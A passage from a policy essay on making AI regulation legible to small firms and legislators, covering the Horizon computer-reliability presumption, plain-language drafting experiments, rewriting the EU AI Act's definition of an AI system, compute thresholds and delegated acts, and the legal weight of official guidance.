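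The presumption made it harder for sub-postmasters to defend themselves. In *The presumption that computers are reliable*, published in *Counsel* magazine, Mason explains that a defendant should in principle need only a little evidence to challenge it. The side relying on the computer must then prove that it worked. But Fujitsu and the Post Office held the records with the best evidence of Horizon's faults, so a sub-postmaster who knew only that the figures were wrong had little to show the court.

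It is less clear how many convictions the old safeguard would have prevented. In 1993 the country's highest court held that a store detective familiar with a shop's tills could confirm that they were working. A Post Office employee might have given similar evidence about Horizon. The presumption was also one cause among several. In *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, Thimbleby blames "management in denial" as well, and the Post Office failed to disclose evidence that would have helped defendants.

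In Diver's terms, the rule was very clear and easy to apply but had poor fit. Plainer English would not have helped, because the words were already plain and the mistake was in the assumption about computers behind them. Thimbleby notes that the presumption speeds up trials and lets courts avoid technical examination. This helps when nobody disputes the evidence, but in the Horizon cases the courts needed that examination.

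Reform has been slow. The Ministry of Justice asked the public for evidence between January and April 2025 in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records a member of the House of Lords asking in February 2026 what the result was. In September 2026 the government's website still listed the request as closed, without an outcome.

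Bringing back section 69 unchanged would require proof that every phone and server worked correctly. The Ministry of Justice points out that this would take a lot of time because criminal cases now contain so much digital material. A narrower rule could require anyone relying on a disputed system to disclose its known faults, which would give a defendant something to examine without requiring proof for every text message.

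### "Super Intelligence"

A legal term can also become harder to understand when officials start using a different name for it. On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered US federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their communications and policy documents. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, explains that existing statutes, regulations and contracts keep the old term. In the order, "Super Intelligence" means whatever federal law already defines as artificial intelligence.

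That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set. It probably includes a spam filter that learned from examples. In the technology industry, however, "superintelligence" (SI) usually means a hypothetical system that exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. A small firm asked on a federal form whether its product uses SI could honestly answer no when the correct answer is yes.

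Others have kept the old name or given the new one a different meaning. Giella (2026) reports in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that California's governor told state agencies to keep using "artificial intelligence". Ted Lieu, a member of Congress, predicted that Congress would reserve "SI" for language models at or near superintelligence. Giella also found a State Department page that describes a project as an effort on "Super Intelligence" and then refers to "AI" four times.

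So far this confusion concerns labels, and Giella doesn't describe anyone breaking a law because of it. The risk is greater in new legislation. Senator Bernie Sanders has called for a ban on superintelligence. A bill that used that word with the order's definition would ban spam filters, while the industry's definition might cover no existing product. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* advises organisations to prepare for two vocabularies that sometimes refer to the same systems and sometimes may not. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, a deadline that Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026) calculated as 28 November. Until Congress enacts a new definition, readers have to translate between agencies' documents and the statutes behind them.

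### How much do legislators need to understand?

One view is that legislators need to understand only a law's aims. They vote on the safety of medicines without knowing much chemistry, and no member could master every bill. On this view, they should decide which harms from AI to prevent and what trade-offs are acceptable, and leave the technical details to an agency. The opposing view is that people can't oversee a rule they don't understand. Legislators who know only what a bill is for can't tell whether it will work, or whether an amendment that looks technical would make it ineffective.

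The older cases are evidence against relying on specialists alone. Officials chose MTOPS, government delegations negotiated the Wassenaar wording, and a body of legal experts recommended dropping section 69. Many of these people were experts, but not always in the relevant subject. For instance, the negotiators may have known a lot about weapons exports but not how a researcher reports a flaw in a browser.

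But a legislator with no training in engineering or mathematics could have asked whether a buyer might connect several smaller computers, who else uses the techniques of intrusion software, or how a defendant would find out about a fault. The legislator would need independent advice to judge the answers, as Congress had from its auditors on MTOPS. Even good advice doesn't guarantee action. The government kept MTOPS for more than five years after the auditors called the system ineffective.

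The view that legislators need to understand only a rule's aims is more convincing for the details of a test than for the threshold that determines who must run it. A legislator can leave the design of a cyberattack evaluation to specialists and still vote sensibly on whether to require one. But changing a compute threshold changes who is covered. Before voting to raise it, the legislator could ask for a list of the models that would no longer be covered. If only the developers can supply that list, the legislator has to take their word for what the amendment would do.

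## Plain-language drafting and how well it works

Plain-language drafting is a set of techniques for wording AI rules so that their readers can follow them, without changing what the rules mean. Experiments show that it usually helps readers understand, though many still misunderstand the improved text, and a careless rewrite can change the law.

### The techniques

Each technique repairs a different fault.

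| Technique | What it repairs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One idea per sentence | Readers forget one condition while working through the next | "Test the system before sale. Test it again after any major change." |
| A definition next to the sentence that uses the term | Readers don't notice that a familiar word has a special meaning | A note on what "provider" means beside the provider's duties |
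| An active verb with a named duty-holder | Readers can't tell who has to act | "The provider must keep a log" instead of "A log shall be kept" |
| An example | Readers can't connect an abstract category with their own product | "A tool that ranks job applicants is high-risk." |
| A table | Readers mix up which condition goes with which result | Each type of system beside its deadline |
| A formula | Words leave the steps of a calculation unclear | Compute used for the change ÷ original training compute > ⅓ |

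The AI Act puts more than sixty definitions in one article near the beginning. A reader who goes straight to a later article may not realise that even "risk" has a legal definition. Defining the term mid-sentence would make that sentence harder to read, so the definition is usually best placed in a separate sentence beside it.

Formulas and forms also need instructions for when a number is missing. Joseph Kimble's *Answering the Critics of Plain Language* (1994–95) describes how the Document Design Center, an American research group, revised a tax form for people selling their homes. The instruction to subtract line 9f from line 8a confused people who had no reason to fill in line 9f. The new version explained what to do in that case. This and other changes raised the share of users who performed well from 10 to 55 per cent. A form for the EU's one-third test would need a similar instruction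 for firms that don't know how much compute the original developer used.

### Plain-language policies

Most official plain-language policies cover explanations of the law rather than the law itself. The U.S. *Plain Writing Act of 2010* requires federal agencies to write clearly in new documents that help people claim benefits, file taxes or comply with federal rules, but it explicitly excludes regulations. If a federal agency issued a rule on AI evaluations, the Act would require plain language in the agency's leaflet about the rule but not in the rule itself. Nobody can enforce the Act in court. An executive order of January 2011, quoted on the U.S. government's *Plain Language* website, partly filled the gap for regulations by stating that they must be "written in plain language, and easy to understand".

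New Zealand passed its own plain language law in 2022. The Lawyer Mag's *No more fustians* explains that it applies only to documents in English and requires agencies to appoint "plain language officers". A later government decided to repeal it. Its cabinet paper, the Public Service Commission's *Repealing the Plain Language Act 2022*, calls the aim worthy but argues that legislation is the wrong way to pursue it and that repeal would spare agencies compliance work. When the repeal bill passed its first reading in April 2025, the responsible minister, Judith Collins, called the Act a waste of time and money in *Plain Language Act Repeal Bill Passes First Reading*. The New Zealand Parliament's page *Plain Language Act Repeal Bill* (2026) showed the bill at its second reading in September 2026, so the Act was still in force then. The government's objections concern administration and don't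 address whether the Act made documents easier to understand.

The UK Office of the Parliamentary Counsel advises its drafters to use short sentences and ordinary vocabulary. The EU institutions' *Joint Practical Guide* calls for clear, simple and precise laws and warns against overlong sentences. EU drafters also have to write for translation into 24 official languages, so an idiom that seems plain to English readers may be hard to translate.

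ISO 24495 is a voluntary international standard for plain language. Its first part appeared in 2023, and a second part covers legal communication. Under the standard, a document should give readers the information they need, and they should be able to find it easily, understand it and use it. These criteria are close to what legibility means for an AI rule, and a drafter can't confirm that a text meets them without watching people use it.

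### Tests on readers

In *Comprehension of legal contracts by non-experts*, Masson and Waldron (1994) rewrote contracts in three stages. First they removed or replaced archaic and redundant terms. Next they simplified the words and sentence structure. Finally they defined the legal terms or replaced them with simpler ones. Readers without legal training then paraphrased the contracts and answered questions about them.

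Simpler words and sentences reliably improved comprehension, but it stayed low. According to Kimble, scores rose from 15 to 36 per cent in one test and from 50.5 to 66 per cent in the other. He correctly describes the first change as an improvement of 140 per cent, but readers of the simpler version still got almost two-thirds of that test wrong.

Kimble collected many such comparisons and ran four tests of his own, in which half of each group read the original and half read a plain version.

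| Text | Readers | Correct with the original | Correct with the plain version |
|---|---|---|---|
| US administrative rule | Inexperienced readers | 43% | 86% |
| Michigan agency's contract | 27 agency staff | 54% | 78% |
| Michigan agency's contract | 38 law students | 66% | 81% |
| South African statute | 43 law students | 60% | 70% |
| South African statute | 24 law-school staff | 56% | 68% |
| UK Timeshare Act, all 12 questions | Law students | 87% | 91% |
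| UK Timeshare Act, one question on its scope | Law students | 48% | 94% |

The most important result for AI rules comes from the Timeshare Act, which the writing consultant Martin Cutts shortened by about a quarter. Readers' average score hardly changed, but the share of correct answers almost doubled on a question central to whom and what the Act covered. A drafter with limited time should therefore probably start with the provisions on scope.

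These figures warrant caution because Kimble campaigns for plain language, rewrote the contract himself and had his research assistant write the questions for all four of his tests. Some groups were also small, with about 12 law-school staff reading each version of the statute. The gains varied widely. In one study he cites, a plain version of an insurance policy led to more errors than the original until the researchers revised it further and added examples. If small-firm owners did as well with a rewritten AI Act as the law-school staff did with the rewritten statute, about a third of their answers would still be wrong.

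### Clauses inside clauses

Other experiments have tried to find out which features of legal writing cause the difficulty. The main one is centre-embedding, in which a writer sets one clause inside another, as in this invented duty:

*The provider whose system a deployer whom the authority has warned uses must keep a log.*

The sentence is grammatical and contains no technical term that this audience would lack. But a reader meets the provider, the system, the deployer and the authority before learning what the provider must do, and has to hold all four in memory. The same duty is much easier with the clauses in sequence:

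*If the authority has warned a deployer, the provider of that deployer's system must keep a log.*

The cognitive scientists Eric Martínez, Francis Mollica and Edward Gibson studied this problem in contracts in 2022. MIT's *Objection: No one can understand what you're saying* explains that they compared about 3.5 million words of contracts with film scripts, newspapers, academic papers and other writing. Contracts contained far more centre-embedding, which places one clause in the middle of another. In one passage about severance pay, for example, a definition of "Total Payments" interrupted the sentence before the reader learned that the payments would fall. The researchers' version finished the sentence first and then gave the definition.

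They then tested 184 people on excerpts with and without the typical features of legal writing. Centre-embedding, which puts one clause in the middle of another, interfered most with what readers remembered. Rare words also caused difficulty, and readers did better when "tenant" replaced "lessee". Passive verbs and unusual capital letters made no difference.

Janet Randall's *Tackling Legalese* (2014) reports experiments with jury instructions in which passives did reduce comprehension, so the finding about passives isn't universal. Jurors often hear their instructions read aloud and can't go back over a sentence, which may explain some of the disagreement. Active verbs are worth using in a statute anyway, because they force the drafter to name who has the duty. Someone who reads "a log shall be kept" may understand every word and still not know who must keep it.

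In 2023 the same three researchers gave more than 100 American lawyers the tests that non-lawyers had taken. The MIT News article *Even lawyers don't like legalese* gives the approximate results.

| Readers | Recalled from the original | Recalled from the plain version |
|---|---|---|
| Non-lawyers | 38% | 45–50% |
| Lawyers | 45% | Just over 50% |

Non-lawyers who read the plain version remembered at least as much as lawyers who read the original. Both groups still forgot roughly half of what they read, although an owner checking a rule can usually keep the text open.

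A second group of lawyers rated the plain contracts as better written and equally enforceable, though no court ruled on them. Adams Drafting's *Lawyer Attitudes to Contracts Legalese*, written by a contract specialist, argues that flaws in the study's design make its conclusions misleading. This criticism applies more to the findings on why lawyers write as they do than to the recall scores.

The researchers had concluded that lawyers probably write this way because they copy old contracts and insert new conditions into existing sentences. They tested that idea in *Even Laypeople Use Legalese* (Martínez, Mollica and Gibson, 2024). In the first experiment, 200 people with no legal text to copy from wrote either a law against a crime, such as arson, or a story about someone committing it. Centre-embedding appeared in 48.1 per cent of the sentences in the laws, compared with 5.8 per cent in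 the stories. Writers then had to add new details to half the texts, but this did not significantly increase centre-embedding.

An obvious explanation is that a story doesn't have to state conditions precisely. Adams Drafting, in *Another Misleading Attempt to Explain Why Legalese Is the Way It Is*, objects that such texts are less constrained than laws. The second experiment partly answers this. Another 80 people wrote either a law or a tour guide's description of the same law for foreign visitors. The figures were 54.6 per cent for the laws and 25.7 per cent for the descriptions. The gap shrank from 42 percentage points to 29, so the type of text seems to matter, but people still wrote much more convoluted sentences when writing laws.

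Martínez and colleagues suggest that people use the style to signal authority, much as magic spells use rhyme. The experiment doesn't rule out copying as a cause in real legislatures, because its participants revised their texts only once, while many people amend a law over decades. A drafting office won't get rid of the style just by hiring people without legal training. The researchers also report that several decades of American plain-language policies have done little or nothing to simplify federal law.

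### The tax-law rewrites

In the 1990s Australia, New Zealand and the UK began rewriting their income tax laws, in the largest tests of plain drafting so far. New Zealand's government hoped to reduce costs for officials and taxpayers by improving the structure and using formulas, tables and flowcharts. It finished with a new Income Tax Act in 2007. The UK produced seven rewritten Acts between 2001 and 2010. Australia passed a new Act in 1997 but stopped before it had fully replaced the 1936 Act, so Australian taxpayers still have to use both.

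The new laws are better organised, but the evidence that they helped ordinary taxpayers is weak. Evaluators relied largely on readability formulas, which showed modest gains, and on the opinions of tax professionals. Neither shows whether people now fill in their tax returns correctly. Professionals also had to learn new section numbers and work out whether old court decisions still applied to the new wording.

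The projects had limited scope to simplify because they mostly had to preserve the existing tax rules, including their exceptions. Australia's work on its Corporations Law in the same decade went further. Kimble describes how a team that included a legislative drafter and a plain-language expert cut one main section from 15,000 words to 2,000, after 23 testing sessions with likely users. But the team had a mandate to simplify and dropped many unnecessary requirements, so plain wording accounts for only part of the reduction.

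### Rewriting the definition of an AI system

The AI Act's definition of "AI system" determines whether most of the Act can apply to a product. It is a single sentence of 54 words. A plain version might read:

*An AI system is a computer system that works out from its input how to produce a result. The result may be a forecast, a text or picture, some advice or a decision. The result can affect the real world or the online world. The system can work at least partly without human help. It may keep learning while people use it. People may spell out its goals or leave them unstated.*

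The Flesch reading-ease score, a common readability formula, gives higher numbers to easier texts:

*score = 206.835 − 1.015 × (words ÷ sentences) − 84.6 × (syllables ÷ words)*

Most texts score between 0 and 100, and plain English is usually put at 60 or above.

| | Words | Sentences | Syllables | Flesch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Act's definition | 54 | 1 | 106 | −14.0 |
| Plain version | 72 | 6 | 98 | 79.5 |

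The rewrite does very well by this measure, but it fails as law because it changes the meaning of every phrase. The left-hand column below gives the Act's definition in order.

| The Act | Plain version | Change in legal meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "'AI system' means a machine-based system | a computer system | Could seem to leave out a robot or vehicle |
| that is designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy | can work at least partly without human help | Asks what the system can do instead of how its maker designed it, and clearly requires some autonomy |
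| and that may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment, | may keep learning while people use it | Could leave out ways of adapting that aren't learning |
| and that, for explicit or implicit objectives, | People may spell out its goals or leave them unstated | Could leave out goals that emerge from training data without anyone choosing them |
| infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs | works out from its input how to produce a result | Could include a calculator, which "works out" a sum |
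| such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions | a forecast, a text or picture, some advice or a decision | Turns open examples into what looks like a full list, and leaves out sound |
| that can influence physical or virtual environments" | can affect the real world or the online world | Leaves out virtual settings that aren't online, such as a simulation on one computer |

The word "forecast" can also mislead readers. In machine learning, a prediction can be a judgement about the present, such as whether an email is spam, but most people think a forecast concerns the future. The owner of a spam filter could therefore read the plain version and wrongly conclude that the filter isn't an AI system.

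Splitting the sentence changed the meaning too. The Act uses "means" to introduce a complete definition, while the plain version uses "is", which could introduce a general description, so a reader can't tell which of its six sentences a product must satisfy. The Act also leaves it slightly unclear whether all outputs or only decisions must be able to influence an environment. The plain version allows only one reading, with no note that the Act is ambiguous.

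The formula can't detect any of this because it depends only on sentence length and syllables per word (Stuff, *Research shows most online consumer contracts are incomprehensible but still legally binding*, 2019). Replacing "can" with "can't" in the third sentence reverses its meaning but leaves the score at 79.5. The formula treats "FLOP" as being as easy as "cat" because both have one syllable.

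Length isn't a reliable guide to comprehension either. *Beyond Readability*, a study of medical texts, expanded a doctor's notes from 326 words to 1,219 to make the connections between ideas clearer, and readers remembered the longer version better. Expanding a document about a clinical trial in the same way helped little.

A readability score is still an easy way to find sentences that need attention, and a score of −14 is a good reason to look at this one. But you can't tell from the score whether the new sentence is correct or whether anyone understands it.

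### Plain versions written by AI

A language model can produce a plain version of a law in seconds, and researchers have often judged the results by similar formulas. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Learning Complex Legal Concepts through Storytelling* (2024) compared Wikipedia's definitions of 20 legal concepts with stories that models wrote to explain them. GPT-4's stories were the simplest on measures such as sentence length and school reading level, but the plain definition above would also do well on those measures. GPT-4 is now several generations old, and current models probably write more fluently, but fluent writing makes errors harder to notice.

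A more useful error rate would count changes in legal meaning. Lawyers could divide the original into separate legal points, as in the table, and check whether each one survived. Even a low rate can add up. If a model preserves each point 98 per cent of the time, and a section contains 50 points, the chance that the whole section is correct is

*0.98⁵⁰ = 0.36, or 36 per cent,*

assuming that the errors are independent. The kind of error also matters. An optional step that becomes a duty, as in the TERE4AI test, costs a firm money, while a missing duty could harm the people its product affects.

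### Hard sentences and hard concepts

Critics of plain language argue that legal texts are difficult because their ideas are difficult, so simpler words either leave the difficulty in place or remove something the law needs. They also warn that courts have spent years settling what the old words mean, so new words will start new disputes. Robyn Penman, a communication researcher, added that plain language won't reduce litigation because law consists of interpreting words.

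The experiments partly answer the first argument by showing that some of the difficulty comes from the writing. Readers did better when researchers moved a definition out of the middle of a sentence, although the concepts stayed the same. But better sentences can't fix the difficulty that comes from the legal concepts. Masson and Waldron examined their readers' wrong answers and found that people also struggled with these concepts, particularly when they conflicted with the readers' existing beliefs.

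Kimble replies that technical terms make up a small part of any legal document, less than 3 per cent in one study. This reply is weak for AI law, because a rare word can be decisive. "Infers" is only one of the 54 words in the definition of an AI system, but whether a product counts as AI depends largely on it.

There is less evidence on whether plain drafting causes new disputes. Keating (2019), in the *Scribes Journal of Legal Writing*, reports no observable increase in litigation after the rise of plain drafting, and finds that courts interpret plain clauses according to their purpose. A few expensive disputes about particular words might not show up in the total, though. The risk also depends on the text being rewritten. Few courts have interpreted the AI Act yet, so a rewrite would disturb little case law. But its definition of an AI system closely follows one that the OECD, an organisation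 of mostly wealthy countries, agreed for use across borders, so a plainer European definition could leave a company with two tests to apply.

A cautious drafter can repair the sentence and leave the legal terms alone:

*A machine-based system is an AI system if it meets three conditions. Its design lets it operate with varying levels of autonomy. It infers from its input how to generate outputs. Those outputs can influence physical or virtual environments. Examples of outputs are predictions, content, recommendations and decisions. The objectives may be explicit or implicit. The system may also adapt after deployment, but it need not.*

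This version is much closer to the Act and makes it clearer that adapting is optional. Its Flesch score is only 42, far below that of the version that changed the law. The syntax is no longer a problem, so the remaining difficulty is mainly the words "autonomy" and "infers". An owner who doesn't know what it means for software to infer something needs examples of products the rule covers and products it doesn't.

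"Systemic risk" is even harder to put into plain language because it has no everyday equivalent, whereas a drafter can replace "lessee" with "tenant." "Serious risk" would be wrong, since a faulty medical device can be a serious risk to its user without being systemic. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the abilities of the most capable general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread widely. A reader who has worked in a bank may also think of one lender's failure bringing down others, and prior beliefs of this kind misled Masson and Waldron's readers.

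Shorter sentences would make that definition easier to follow, but readers would still need evaluations and expert judgement to determine which abilities count and whether a particular model has them. A drafter can, however, put the 10²⁵ FLOP presumption first, so that most small firms can see, without mastering the concept, that the heaviest duties are unlikely to apply to them.

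## Splitting a rule between statute, technical annex and guidance

Even a carefully repaired definition of an AI system needs examples, and a statute seldom has room for them. A common compromise divides the rule among three documents. The statute states the duty in plain words, an annex or agency rule holds the numbers, and guidance explains both. An invented rule on testing might read like this:

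| Layer | Text |
|---|---|
| Statute | "Anyone who develops one of the most capable AI models must test it for dangerous abilities before release." |
| Annex | "A model is one of the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP." |
| Guidance | "If you adapted another company's model on a few rented chips, your training was far below this limit." |

A legislator can debate the first sentence and an engineer can check the second, while most small-firm owners need to read only the third. The drawback is that the three documents can become inconsistent. For example, a European Commission FAQ written before the 2026 Omnibus gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the duties for listed high-risk uses. A firm relying on a saved copy would be preparing for a date sixteen months too early.

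### Who can change the number

The EU AI Act departs slightly from this pattern because it puts the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold in an article of the statute. But under *Article 51*, the Commission "shall adopt delegated acts" to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art, so in practice the number works like an annex. The Commission can also change the list of high-risk uses, which it must review every year.

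To change the threshold, the Commission drafts a delegated act and consults experts from the national governments. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), both institutions receive all the documents when those experts do. After the Commission adopts the act, either institution has three months to object, and can extend this by another three. The act takes effect only if neither objects. They can also revoke the Commission's power to change the threshold, but they can't rewrite the act.

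California's SB 53 leaves decisions about its thresholds to the legislature. The law itself contains both the 10²⁶ figure and the $500 million revenue test. The state's Department of Technology only makes annual recommendations about them, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025). California's register of agency reports lists the first recommendations as due on 1 January 2027, under the entry *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*.

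The department's instructions give unusual weight to legibility. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, as published by Public.Law, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how complex that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. It should aim for earlier and simpler determinations where possible. The department must also recommend definitions that keep the law focused on models "at the frontier". That focus is in tension with the law's concern about catastrophic risk, which is a reason to lower the threshold over time.

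| Route | Who decides | What elected members can do | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission guidelines | The Commission | Comment | About three months in 2025, from the start of the consultation |
| EU delegated act | The Commission | Block the change but not amend it | Drafting time, then usually three to six months for objections |
| Amendment to SB 53 | The legislature and the governor | Amend or reject it | About a year from the recommendation, because ordinary California laws take effect the following January |
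| Amendment to the AI Act | The European Parliament and the Council | Amend or reject it | Under eight months for the Omnibus |

A delegated act should be much faster than a new statute, but the Commission has been slow to use it. The threshold was still 10²⁵ in the text as amended on 27 July 2026, nearly two years after the Act entered into force. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that the Commission planned to brief governments on an update that September. By the following April, it still had not committed to an update. Meanwhile, the EU's legislature took less than eight months to pass the Omnibus, which fills 41 pages of the Official Journal.

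The Commission could also choose a new compute threshold before it has settled what the threshold is supposed to identify. LexisNexis reports that the Commission's 2026 priorities include reviewing the threshold but not working on the criteria for systemic risk.

The debate over the EU's threshold seems to weaken the main argument for leaving the number to an agency, which is that it is a technical matter. Bertuzzi reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own firms. Whether that is worth some loss of oversight is a political decision, and elected members should be able to influence it.

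A statute could leave the main choice with the legislature by stating what the threshold is for and letting the agency move it only within a set range, say 10²⁵ to 10²⁷ FLOP. It could also require the agency to list the models that each proposed change would add or remove, so that legislators could judge whether to use their veto. Small firms would have little extra to read when the threshold moved. The ten-person firm used about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for its fine-tuning, which is far below that range.

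### The help a small firm can find

The European Commission opened its AI Act help desk and information platform in October 2025. RPC's *EU Commission advances AI Act rollout with new Service Desk* notes that the Act didn't require the platform until August 2026. The Commission's *Commission launches AI Act Service Desk and Single Information Platform* lists three tools: a compliance checker, a browsable copy of the Act, and a form for sending questions to the help desk's specialists.

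The platform launched in English, French and German, and the Commission planned to add the other official languages in early 2026. The European Commission's *EU AI Act Compliance Checker* page describes the checker as a beta version. When last tested, on 30 September 2025, the platform did not meet the technical standard for accessible websites, according to the Commission's *Accessibility statement*. This could prevent some owners with disabilities from using it.

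A firm that prefers to read has plenty of material.

| Document | Date | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | June 2024 | 144 pages |
| Guidelines on banned practices | February 2025 | 140 pages |
| Guidelines on general-purpose models | July 2025 | 35 pages |
| Digital Omnibus on AI | July 2026 | 41 pages |
| Official FAQ | Updated regularly | 10,000 words |

The first four come to about 360 pages. At three minutes a page, an owner would need about 18 hours to read them once. Few owners need to read everything, but an owner has to know something about the law to choose the right pages.

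There is little evidence of how many small firms use the official help. The Commission compiled its FAQ partly from questions asked at webinars and sent in by stakeholders, so some firms clearly ask for help. Heavy traffic to the Future of Life Institute's rival checker suggests considerable demand, although one person can make many visits.

The Omnibus adds help for firms that already know they have a high-risk system. Small and medium-sized firms will be able to describe their systems on a simplified form, which the outside bodies that assess products must accept. The amended article sets no deadline for the Commission to produce the form. The Commission must also publish practical examples of how to support staff's AI literacy and, by 2 September 2027, a template for monitoring products after sale. National authorities "may" advise small firms but don't have to. EUbusiness' *Final green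 light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a separate duty for the Commission to explain how makers of products already under safety law can comply with as little burden as possible.

Providers of high-risk systems need a quality management system, a set of written procedures for designing, testing and correcting their products. The original Act let only microenterprises, which have fewer than ten staff, use a simplified version, so the ten-person firm did not qualify. The Omnibus extends the simplified version to all small and medium-sized firms, unless they have "partner" or "linked" enterprises. If another company owns a quarter of the ten-person firm, the firm will usually have a partner enterprise and no longer qualify. The firm's owner would have to look this up in a Commission recommendation from 2003.

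The trade association ACT had complained that the high-risk duties were disproportionate for small companies. In *What European startups and SMEs should know* (2026), it says the Omnibus addresses several of its members' concerns but leaves gaps. Most of the Omnibus's measures reduce the work of complying, but they do less for an owner who can't tell whether the product is high-risk.

The United States has required official guides for small businesses for much longer. Under the Small Business Regulatory Enforcement Fairness Act of 1996 (SBREFA), a federal agency must publish a plain-language compliance guide for any rule that will significantly affect a substantial number of small organisations. In 2001 the GAO concluded that the requirement had had little effect on agencies' practices. Congress tightened it in 2007, and agencies must now publish the guide by the day the rule takes effect.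 The EU has no general rule of this kind. The AI Act sets deadlines for some guidance but not all, which may partly explain why some appeared only two weeks before the duties took effect. SBREFA doesn't apply to states, so it didn't require California to write a guide to SB 53.

An official guide for small firms can still be long. In 2014 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, published one for small lenders that had to use new mortgage forms. It ran to about a hundred pages, though this was far shorter than the rule and its official explanation, which together took up almost 1,900.

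### What guidance is worth in law

Guidance can be wrong, and the firm that relied on it usually bears the loss. In the 1980s Charles Richmond, a former welder for the US Navy, asked the Navy how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. The answer was out of date, so he earned too much and lost six months of payments. In 1990 the Supreme Court ruled that the government didn't have to pay him. Private legal advice may not protect a firm either. The EU Court of Justice ruled in 2013 that companies in a cartel can be fined even if a lawyer told them their arrangement was legal.

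The European Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. In a case about cartel fines, the Court of Justice held that the Commission can't depart from its own published guidelines without giving a good reason. A developer that follows the 2025 guidelines therefore has fairly good protection against the Commission. The ten-person firm is more exposed when it sells its CV filter, because a national authority will normally supervise that product and a rejected applicant might sue.

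Legislators can give firms stronger protection.

| Protection | Example | What the firm gains | What remains at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-binding guidance | The Commission's 2025 guidelines | A good forecast of how the Commission will act | A court can disagree |
| Presumption of conformity | A harmonised technical standard | Authorities presume that the firm complies with the requirements the standard covers | Authorities can show otherwise, and the standard may not cover every duty |
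| Safe harbour | An AI regulatory sandbox, where a firm develops a product under an authority's supervision | No fines under the Act if the firm keeps to the agreed plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith | The firm can still owe compensation for harm |
| Binding ruling | An EU customs decision on how to classify a product | An answer about the firm's own product that authorities must follow, normally for three years | The ruling fails if the firm described the product wrongly |

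A small firm that is unsure whether a rule covers its product would probably benefit most from a binding ruling, because it wouldn't have to apply a general explanation to its own case. The AI Act has no such procedure for small firms. The nearest equivalent lets developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP ask the Commission to decide that a model doesn't belong in the systemic-risk class.

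Rulings take a lot of staff time. If 10,000 firms a year each asked for one and an official needed two days to answer, the work would take 20,000 working days, or about 91 full-time staff. The Commission's AI enforcement unit had 36 staff in August 2026. Publishing the rulings without the firms' names would reduce demand, because many later firms could find a ruling on a product like their own. It would also create the catalogue of worked examples that Schnitzer and colleagues recommended.

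Safe harbours are cheaper, but the AI Act's safe harbour covers only firms in a sandbox, and the Omnibus postponed the deadline for national sandboxes to 2 August 2027. American wage law has a broader version. An employer that relied in good faith on a written interpretation from the official in charge of wage rules has a complete defence, even if a court later finds the interpretation wrong. The workers then can't recover their unpaid wages. A similar defence in AI law would protect the owner of a faulty CV filter from claims by the applicants it rejected. A fairer version would cancel the fine but leave the firm liable for compensation, as the sandbox rule does.

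SBREFA offers weaker protection. When an agency seeks a penalty against a small business, a court may consider the compliance guide's content in deciding whether the amount is reasonable, so a misleading guide could reduce a fine without cancelling it.

### Simplexity

Guidance can mislead readers even when most of its sentences are true. Joshua Blank and Leigh Osofsky, American tax law professors, use "simplexity" for official explanations that make complex law look simple without indicating what they omit. In 2017 they examined the plain-language publications of the Internal Revenue Service, the US tax authority, and found that some presented disputed law as settled, some added the agency's own interpretation, and some omitted exceptions. These simplifications could favour either the government or the taxpayer.

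Leaving an exception out of simple guidance can cost people money. A simple leaflet tells business owners to keep a receipt for every expense they deduct from their taxable income. But since a 1930 case about the Broadway performer George M. Cohan, American courts have been able to accept a reasonable estimate when someone clearly spent the money but can't prove how much. The exception excludes some expenses, such as travel, but an owner who has lost the receipts for office supplies and follows the leaflet may give up a deduction that an owner with an accountant might learn to claim.

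Blank and Osofsky consider this unfair, because people who can afford advice learn the exceptions while everyone else follows the simple version. The simple version can also hurt taxpayers when it is too generous, because they can't hold the IRS to its publications in court.

According to the AI Act's official FAQ, firms can sell or use AI systems outside the regulated categories "without any requirements". But providers and deployers of any AI system must support their staff's AI literacy. The FAQ covers that duty elsewhere, but the owner of a spam filter might stop reading after the first answer.

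The best argument for the simple version is that most people need nothing more. While preparing the Act, the Commission estimated that 85 per cent of AI systems would fall outside the regulated categories. Their owners would gain little from a long list of exceptions. A full explanation can also confuse people whose cases are simple. If 20 of 1,000 firms fall under an exception, explaining it to all of them could confuse some of the other 980, whose products are ordinary.

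| Version of the guidance | Ordinary firms that get it right | Exceptional firms that get it right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 931 of 980 (95%) | 0 of 20 | 931 |
| Full | 784 of 980 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 800 |
| Simple, with a specific warning | 931 of 980 (95%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 941 |

With these invented figures, the simple version helps more firms than the full one but fails everyone who needs the exception. The warning does better than both, as long as it doesn't confuse ordinary firms.

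Blank and Osofsky's remedies rely largely on disclosure, such as telling readers when an explanation departs from the formal law or treats an open question as settled. In 2022 the Administrative Conference of the United States, drawing on their research, recommended that agencies let users of chatbots and similar tools reach the underlying law and a human representative. A general disclaimer is much less useful than a specific warning. The official page for Article 51 includes a notice that its plain summary isn't legally binding, but doesn't tell readers that the summary omits the Commission's power to change the threshold. One sentence would be enough: "The Commission can change this number, so check it before each new model."

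### Standards behind a paywall

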